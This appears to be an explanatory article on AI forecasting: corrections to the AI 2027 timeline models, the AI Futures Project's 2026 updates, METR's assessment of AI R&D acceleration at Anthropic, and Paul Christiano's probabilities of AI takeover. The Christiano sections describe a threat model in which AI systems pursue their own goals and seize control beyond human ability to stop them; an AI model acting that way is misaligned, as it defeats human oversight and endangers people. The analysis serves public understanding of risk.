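In the code, AI halfway to a superhuman coder therefore tripled the speed of research, whereas Lifland believed it would not quite double it. titotal had noticed the fault by running the formula backwards to 2022, where it gave a speed of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Correcting the fault moved the forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. Further corrections, many from another critic, Peter Johnson, brought the total delay to 27 months. With Lifland's inputs, the median forecast from the time horizon extension method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

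The group also apologized for the graph, in which it had since found a separate bug. The curve should have made each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The curve therefore rose too steeply in 2025, which, as the group pointed out, made the early data look like weaker support for *AI 2027* than the real model would have.

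The authors stood by superexponential growth. They decided that the 45% weight they had given it was too low, and Lifland put about 90% on it in the next model. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by METR's definition, and only growth faster than exponential can get there in finite time. They answered the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. titotal finds the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, because a person with an enormous amount of time could accomplish a great deal. Even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, the argument doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential, and the forecast date depends on that.

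The two sides also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that precise dates would only reinforce overconfidence. Lifland replied that people deciding whether to go to law school are already implicitly betting on a date for AGI. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the critique's substance but thought titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that curves match past data. He also regretted the word "bad" in the critique's title.

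Lifland had put a revised model on the website on 8 June, eleven days before the critique appeared. The scenario based on the forecast had drawn about a million visitors, but he did not announce the change at first, and he later apologized for that. In July he moved his own AGI median from 2031 to 2033, listing the corrections among his reasons.

### The December 2025 model

On 30 December the AI Futures Project replaced both models with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model still projects METR's time horizons forward, but it ties their growth to "effective compute", the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by improvements in algorithms and data. Companies cannot keep expanding their chips and staff at the present rate for long, and in the model the time horizon grows more slowly once that growth slows.

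The forecast has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all coding, a milestone called Automated Coder. In the second, it matches the "research taste" of the best human researcher, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, it improves itself without human help, and the model estimates how quickly this leads to superintelligence.

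To compare the old and new models, the group set every input to Lifland's median value. With those inputs, time horizon extension had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder under superexponential growth, or September 2028 under exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031, which is "three to five years later" depending on which old curve is used. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025), as first posted on LessWrong, gave the figure as "about 3 years". The group later changed the wording, and on 8 January it corrected a chart, which moved the new dates slightly further back.

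In the five-year version of the delay, the group attributed about two years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, progress would stay twice as fast for good, even though discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The group admitted it had not realized it was making this assumption. The interpolation bug also contributed. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out. The last year came from new values for the inputs, mostly those governing the time horizon, with 0.6 years added because measured progress at the 80% success rate was slower than Lifland had expected.

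So only a small part of the delay came directly from AI falling behind the forecast. This suggests the forecasters are willing to correct their mistakes, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the new dates. A forecast that moves five years when faulty assumptions are fixed could move again when another is found. Kokotajlo calculated that his date for the Automated Coder would be five years later, in 2034, if he assumed exponential instead of superexponential growth, so his result still depended heavily on the curve titotal had criticized.

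Lifland moved his estimate for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. His date for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy.

The model's forecast clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. "I think probably it is my intuitions that are wrong", he wrote, and he kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He put a 9% chance on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on there still being no AGI in 2050.

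He also wrote down what would change his mind. For instance, AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would count towards earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less towards later ones. He mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates and expected to move his dates earlier in his next revision, in one to three months, which he did in April. Since he already expected to move that way, he had a reason to make part of the change immediately.

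### Grading the scenario against 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions against real progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that, overall, real progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Progress relative to the predictions varied widely by measure. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's contribution to the speed of research was also behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

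The grade for time horizons depended on the faulty graph. AI had advanced at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on the website, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's schedule. The authors had thought titotal's complaint about the graph overblown, but the graph made progress that was on schedule look a third too slow.

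The overall 65% is also uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging. When they averaged the predictions individually, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they considered these figures a worse guide. They also graded their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result. By July 2026, with more data, they thought 75% was closer to the truth.

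Although progress was behind the schedule in AI 2027, this did not mean that their current forecasts were too early. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Even on the later dates, coding would be automated before 2029, Kokotajlo's median at the time, and well before Lifland's median in the early 2030s.

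### The January 2026 headlines

Newspapers picked up the new model within days. The AI Futures Project sorted their mistakes by outlet, and its list can be set out as a table:

| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared the old mode with the new model's date | Gave the website's default dates as Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | yes | yes | yes |
| Daily Mirror | yes | yes | yes |
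| The Independent | not listed | yes | yes |
| Washington Post | not listed | yes | yes |
| Inc | yes | not listed | not listed |

The Washington Post also compared the scenario's 2027, which was a mode, with the new medians Kokotajlo had given in a tweet. The medians were at least his own figures, but a median is a different statistic from a mode.

The web page's default dates exaggerated the change most, because they were based on Lifland's inputs, and he has long expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo does. A note at the top left of the page identified the inputs as Lifland's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, and he expected only about a year to pass between full coding automation and superintelligence. But Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), reported that he now expected superintelligence in 2034,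 which looks like a seven-year delay when compared with the scenario's date of 2027.

Inc also misstated the event, opening its article with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said he had rethought "the Timeline for Humanity's End", when he had revised his dates for AI abilities.

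The story then spread to outlets that the group did not list. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* correctly said that autonomous coding would take longer than Kokotajlo "initially predicted". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. Readers of any of these articles would have learned that the dates had moved later, but could not have worked out by how much.

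The group accepted part of the blame for journalists mistakenly comparing a mode with a median. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and published the history of both men's dates. The journalists could still have avoided that mistake, since the November note had been on the front page of *AI 2027* for more than a month before their articles appeared.

### The year in the title

Critics put some of the blame on the title. A year in a title reaches more people than any footnote, and the text did little to correct the impression that 2027 was the predicted date. Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced the scenario as "our best guess", and for more than seven months the front page lacked the note about medians. titotal had pointed out in June 2025 that none of the authors thought 2027 was the median year, but thought the larger problem was that a gripping story, backed by research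 that looked more rigorous than it was, had persuaded people to treat a merely plausible year as a serious forecast.

Careful readers were misled too, including one who was commenting on the AI Futures Project's own announcement of the December model rather than on press coverage. This reader, who had revised their view of the world after reading *AI 2027*, took the news to be "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and wrote that they now trusted the authors somewhat less. Kokotajlo told another commenter there that the medians had been later than 2027 all along.

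The authors can reasonably defend choosing 2027. A scenario has to happen at some time, and 2027 was still Kokotajlo's median in January 2025, three months before publication. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter who had helped make many of the project's choices ranked AI 2027 "close to the very top" among accessible works that try to persuade only if their claims are true.

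None of this explains why the medians were so hard to find. AI 2027 could have stated them on its front page in April 2025 by adding one sentence, without rewriting anything. At least one author had seen the difficulty by then, since Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

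## The AI Futures Project since January 2026: three updates towards earlier dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. The first change, on 2 April, was about a year and a half, and Kokotajlo had said beforehand that he expected to move his dates earlier. The second, on 16 August, was about half a year. On 10 November, five days after METR published evidence from inside Anthropic, the two men and four co-authors moved a more demanding milestone earlier by a year or more.

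### April: a faster trend and a lower threshold

Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the group had given his starting point as mid-2032 when it launched the model. The AI Futures Project listed four reasons:

- It had switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizon measurements.
- It had added results for three newly tested models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
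- Both men now thought the time horizon was doubling faster. Their earlier estimate was every 5.5 months, and the new ones were 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

These reasons overlap, because the shorter doubling time was itself based partly on the new measurements and the new models. The shorter doubling time has a large effect, since ten doublings take 55 months at the old pace and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. The lower threshold reflects a change of opinion about how good an AI coder has to be. Lowering it from three years to one removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. Both reductions are smaller if growth is superexponential, as Kokotajlo assumes.

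The group also cited evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Kokotajlo had said in advance that fast revenue growth would move his dates earlier. The group also gave a little weight to some researchers at AI companies who still expected to automate their own work soon. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least some evidence for it.

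Both men's medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier as well.

### August: coding speed-up and revenue

By August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters were openly unhappy with the time horizon as a basis for forecasting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite value would be enough. It added that reasonable people disagreed about the superexponential curve, which led to very different dates. titotal had made much the same complaint a year earlier. The update kept the method but added two others and combined all three, with each author choosing the weights.

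Their preferred new method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the model follows the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. It needs three inputs, for which Kokotajlo chose an uplift of 2x now, 20x for an Automated Coder, and 5 months per doubling. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

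log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Kokotajlo drew the 2x from sources that disagreed widely. A METR study of software developers had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Answers to an internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April averaged 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, which includes coding.

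The surveys also gave a growth rate. Anthropic's staff had reported 1.25x seven months before they reported 4x, so the excess over 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the model in use at the later survey, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. Kokotajlo still chose a longer doubling time, 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

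Each of these choices moves the result by months:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4x now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 32x needed | 25 | September 2028 |

The full model's median for the required uplift is 32x. Kokotajlo preferred 20x because companies can use AI for coding less efficiently than the model allows for.

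Kokotajlo's published median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. In the full model, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the excess doubles faster as it grows. He then subtracted one more month because events were running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a pace that on its own would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

The revenue method is similar. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into a single score. The authors extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. They assumed current growth of five to seven times a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold, because they expected growth to slow.

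With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. This struck him and made him slightly more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose every input, and the authors admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also looked at the simple model's results before settling on his uplift inputs.

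This update also introduced the rule that forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible progress. The AI Futures Project thought such a forecast would be more informative than one that tried to guess the odds of various slowdowns. It edited its supporting documents to match, so a reader checking them for the assumptions behind the April dates may find the August rule instead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

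On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up research and development at the company. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no fee, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

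Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

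The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models make a difference to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend. The internal models make that interpretation hard to sustain. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

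Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, and that neither 1.3x nor 3x would be surprising.

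METR then guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that it had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It cautioned that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,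 the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and saw only the public version.

Anthropic had itself said in a public report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

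### November: a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project estimated the part of the acceleration that comes from AI at 1.7x. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation would turn METR's outer values of 1.3x and 3x into about 1.2x and 2.4x.

An acceleration of 1.7x put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the group had judged too fast three months before. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

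Lifland and colleagues now all forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They named METR's assessment as the biggest single influence. They said they were publishing quickly because of the urgency, at the risk of some modelling errors.

Lifland's change was larger than Kokotajlo's. In August, his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. Within three months, his forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, was the same year as Kokotajlo's.

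The authors used several rough methods alongside their full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate; no further automation |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | late 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
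| Extend the speed-up gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 | December if staff reports are accurate; July if all meaningful automation came in the past year |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | Better software alone can keep the acceleration going |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | The 1.7x is right |

Most of these six rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if all six were independent. The date in the top row is either July or September, depending on whether the authors allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

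The last method kept the model's inputs unchanged, discarded the simulated histories that did not match METR's estimate of the speed-up, and recorded when the remaining ones reached a Superhuman AI Researcher. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the remaining histories come from the extreme end of the model, where it has been tested least. They also tend to contain very fast growth. Adding the requirement that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2x in May moved the dates later, because many of the remaining histories had been growing differently.

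### Why the model missed

The AI Futures Project treated the surprise as a fault in its model and tried changing both the inputs and the structure. It called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. In August it had expected coding uplift to grow roughly exponentially until AI came close to automating coding, and faster than that afterwards. One of its leading explanations is that the faster phase may have begun sooner than expected, as AI coding approached the Automated Coder level. It also inferred that each additional ECI point must recently have multiplied the benefit to research by more than the previous point did.

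Cotra's explanation of METR's figure makes it clearer how far off the forecast was, because a company that doubles its pace of progress must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two.

1. Capability grows through training compute and through better algorithms. If compute is growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose they supplied half of the old growth: they must then improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2–3x to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.
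2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time. If the two matter about equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a pace 2–3 times as fast takes 4–9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is about 10x.

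Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12x. Kokotajlo's August inputs, carried forward to 10 November, give about 2.5x for coding, where AI helps most. A small correction to the doubling time would not close this gap. Either the August estimate of how much AI was helping was much too low, or something besides AI labour caused much of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Comparing the dates

Set out in order, the headline forecasts look like a single series:

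| Update | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder, median | late 2029 | early 2032 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 | Fastest technically feasible progress |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, "likely" | 2027 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

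Kokotajlo's forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved about a year earlier between August and November. In August, he had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His column shows 2027 for both months, but the two dates refer to different milestones.

The statistic changed as well. A median gives a date, whereas "likely in 2027" gives a year and a vague probability, somewhere above 50%. The TED-AI figure is the probability that TED-AI arrives by a deadline, so readers need the full curves that the group publishes to compare it with the earlier TED-AI dates.

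The April-to-August comparison is uncertain for a different reason. Some of the roughly seven-month change in Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder may come from the new rule on slowdowns. The November condition is also a little looser than August's, since a modest slowdown would satisfy it. The post does not specify how much delay would be substantial, and it also calls for an industry-wide pause.

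The title of the November post, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, is slightly misleading because it suggests a return to the original forecast. In April 2025, 2027 was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were later. By November, they were more confident that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027 than they had been when they published *AI 2027*.

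### Objections to the November forecast

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed reply. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but changed position within weeks and said so.

One objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually accept that AI could speed up AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats top experts in law or management, where data are harder to collect and success is harder to measure. METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, but it has no evidence on whether that would happen. The objection doesn't affect the group's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it weakens the 35–65% for TED-AI, which relies on how the model links the two.

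Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR excluded faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but did not exclude faster growth in experimental compute. A company has good reason to let its researchers run more experiments when they become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x, even if AI helps no more than before. That would explain part of METR's result. But if the effects multiply, an overall 2x still leaves about 1.6x unexplained, which is not far below the figure the AI Futures Project used. Experimental compute would have to be well above twice its trend to overturn the forecast by itself.

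The staff's reported speed-ups are easier to doubt. They came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which people reacted with emoji. Tadepalli works out what even a 7x speed-up would mean: Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The figures fit a rule under which a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, since √50 ≈ 7. OpenAI put this kind of trade-off to its own researchers, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to have frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule,

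1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.3,

so AI had made them about 1.3 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model this would accelerate overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison has limits, because these are another company's staff and the question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. It is still the best reason to think that the answers from Anthropic's staff were far too high, and two of the authors' methods use those answers directly.

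Google DeepMind's recovery also counts against the view that AI-driven research now decides which company leads. Its newest models have caught up with the leading public models on many benchmarks, yet its published figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes the time horizon itself. Naam compared it with data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the tasks AI managed in practice at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 110 at both companies. OpenAI's real horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast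 implied. This counts most against the April update, which relied mainly on the time horizon. The November forecast depends on it much less, but METR's measurement also comes from well-specified tasks, and research at an AI company is often very different.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but not its size. On 18 November he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were starting to expect superintelligence that year. He also thought most of the change should have come months earlier, since the companies had been describing rapid acceleration for some time.

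The AI Futures Project had invited corrections when it published. On 22 November, Tadepalli was still treating the 10 November dates as the group's current forecast and arguing against them.

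## Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center: from the 2023 estimates to the 2026 warning

While the AI Futures Project mostly forecasts what AI will be able to do, Paul Christiano is better known for estimating whether people will stay in control of it. He heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit he founded to work on aligning advanced AI with human interests. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In April 2023 he published a list of probabilities for bad outcomes from AI. In November 2026 he gave a far more alarming set, but most of the new figures also have different deadlines or conditions from the old ones.

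### One person, several percentages

Christiano wrote the 2023 post, "My views on 'doom'", because people often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He thought the question had many versions with different answers, and that people confused dying with having a bad future. His main figures, with the breakdown that *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* later turned into diagrams, were:

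| Event | Probability | Time frame |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | None stated |
| Takeover by AI that humans build | 15% | Before human mental work is basically obsolete |
| Takeover by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% | Further in the future |
| Most humans die | 20% | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
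| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | 46% | Within 10 years of powerful AI |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" meant more than half. The ten-year figures therefore cover the decade after somebody builds such a system, whether in 2028 or 2060. The 46% includes takeovers, mass deaths from other causes such as war, and futures in which people survive but go badly wrong in some other way, such as driving themselves crazy with the new technology.

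A journalist could have accurately quoted Christiano's risk estimate that month as 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. The month before, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed him at 10–20% in a discussion of human extinction. One reader of the new post, whose own estimate was 80–90%, was surprised by the 46%, having expected a figure closer to 20%. Their estimates of a bad future were closer than the reader had thought, but Christiano was much more hopeful that people would survive, because he thought AI systems might care about humans a little even after taking over.

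These estimates were unconditional and allowed for people trying to prevent the worst. In the comments on the post, Christiano also gave conditional estimates. If nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he put the chance of human-built AI taking over at about 50% instead of 15%. If nobody ever made an effort, however far AI advanced, he thought the chance was probably 80–90%. He warned that "no effort" was not a fully coherent assumption, because companies would fix some of the problems just to make their products work.

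He was equally frank about precision. Readers should treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. His example gives a rough measure of the noise. Going from 50% to 66% about doubles the odds, and going from 50% to 33% halves them. Doing the same to the 22% gives

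odds of 0.28 × 2 = 0.56, or 36%

odds of 0.28 ÷ 2 = 0.14, or 12%.

By his own account, then, a later takeover estimate of 12% or 36% need not have meant that he had changed his mind.

### The olympiad forecasts

Nobody can score those probabilities yet, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had put odds on something easier to settle. In late 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would advance fairly smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in jumps that trends don't predict. In the transcript they tested their views against new results as they came in. In October Yudkowsky called one result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he thought EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, might falsify Christiano's view outright.

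Christiano and Yudkowsky found a clearer test in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal standard at any olympiad up to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold, but neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest.

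Both men had thought gold unlikely, so this was hardly a triumph for either. Yudkowsky did better, because he had given at least twice the probability to what happened. On a logarithmic scale, that is worth at least

log₂(16 / 8) = 1 bit.

Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally on such questions would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, but a single further result could undo that. The shift also doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, since the bet was about the speed of progress in mathematics.

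When Christiano wrote up the forecasts in early 2022, he also said how losing would change his views. Gold would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Because he gave the size of each change, readers could have held him to it. Kokotajlo later did something similar with AI revenue, but gave only the direction in which his views would move.

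In November 2026, Christiano said he was "generally very happy" with many of his past predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, was harsher on forecasters in general, writing that even those who expected fast progress had underestimated its speed.

### The November 2026 figures

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto over three nights in the second week of November. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he thought it "reasonably likely" many people would die in the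 process.

He gave more numbers in an interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Together, the lecture and the interview contain five estimates:

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" 1 in 3 | Superintelligence | One year | Development continues on its current path and nobody slows it |
| Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | None |
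| "Significantly more" than 10% | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| About a coin flip | AI takeover | Three years | People build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| "Exceptionally high" | AI takeover | Three years | Governments respond in realistic ways |

Christiano's one in three is an estimate of capability, the probability of AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it. Such a system might still do as it was told. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence within a year, the probability in the third row can't exceed one in three, however fast developers go. So "significantly more than 10%" probably means between 10% and 33%.

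An unconditional three-year estimate would be the most useful figure for readers who just want to know how worried Christiano is. He described that risk only in words in November, but he had given numbers in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put his all-things-considered risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these numbers were a way of showing roughly how big he thought the problem was, and he did not claim to have a model that could produce stable estimates.

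### Which figures can be compared

The September estimates are the best baseline for measuring the November change, because both sets have calendar deadlines and allow for whatever people do to reduce the risk. Christiano sounded more worried in November, and he probably was, but the one-year figures alone are weak evidence of it. His September figure was 4%, and in November he said only that the risk was "more like" 10% than 1%. By ratio, 4% already fits that description, since it is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Halving and doubling the odds, as in his 2023 example, would also spread the 4% over a range from about 2% to 8%.

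Comparisons with 2023 are harder:

| 2023 | 2026 | Can a reader compare them? |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, takeover, no deadline | 15%, loss of control within three years (September) | Only partly; the newer figure covers just the near future |
| About 50%, takeover by human-built AI if nobody tries to prevent it | Coin flip, takeover within three years if people build AI as fast as possible | Roughly; the conditions are similar, but only one has a deadline |
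| 20%, most humans die | No probability given | No |
| 46%, irreversibly bad future | No probability given | No |

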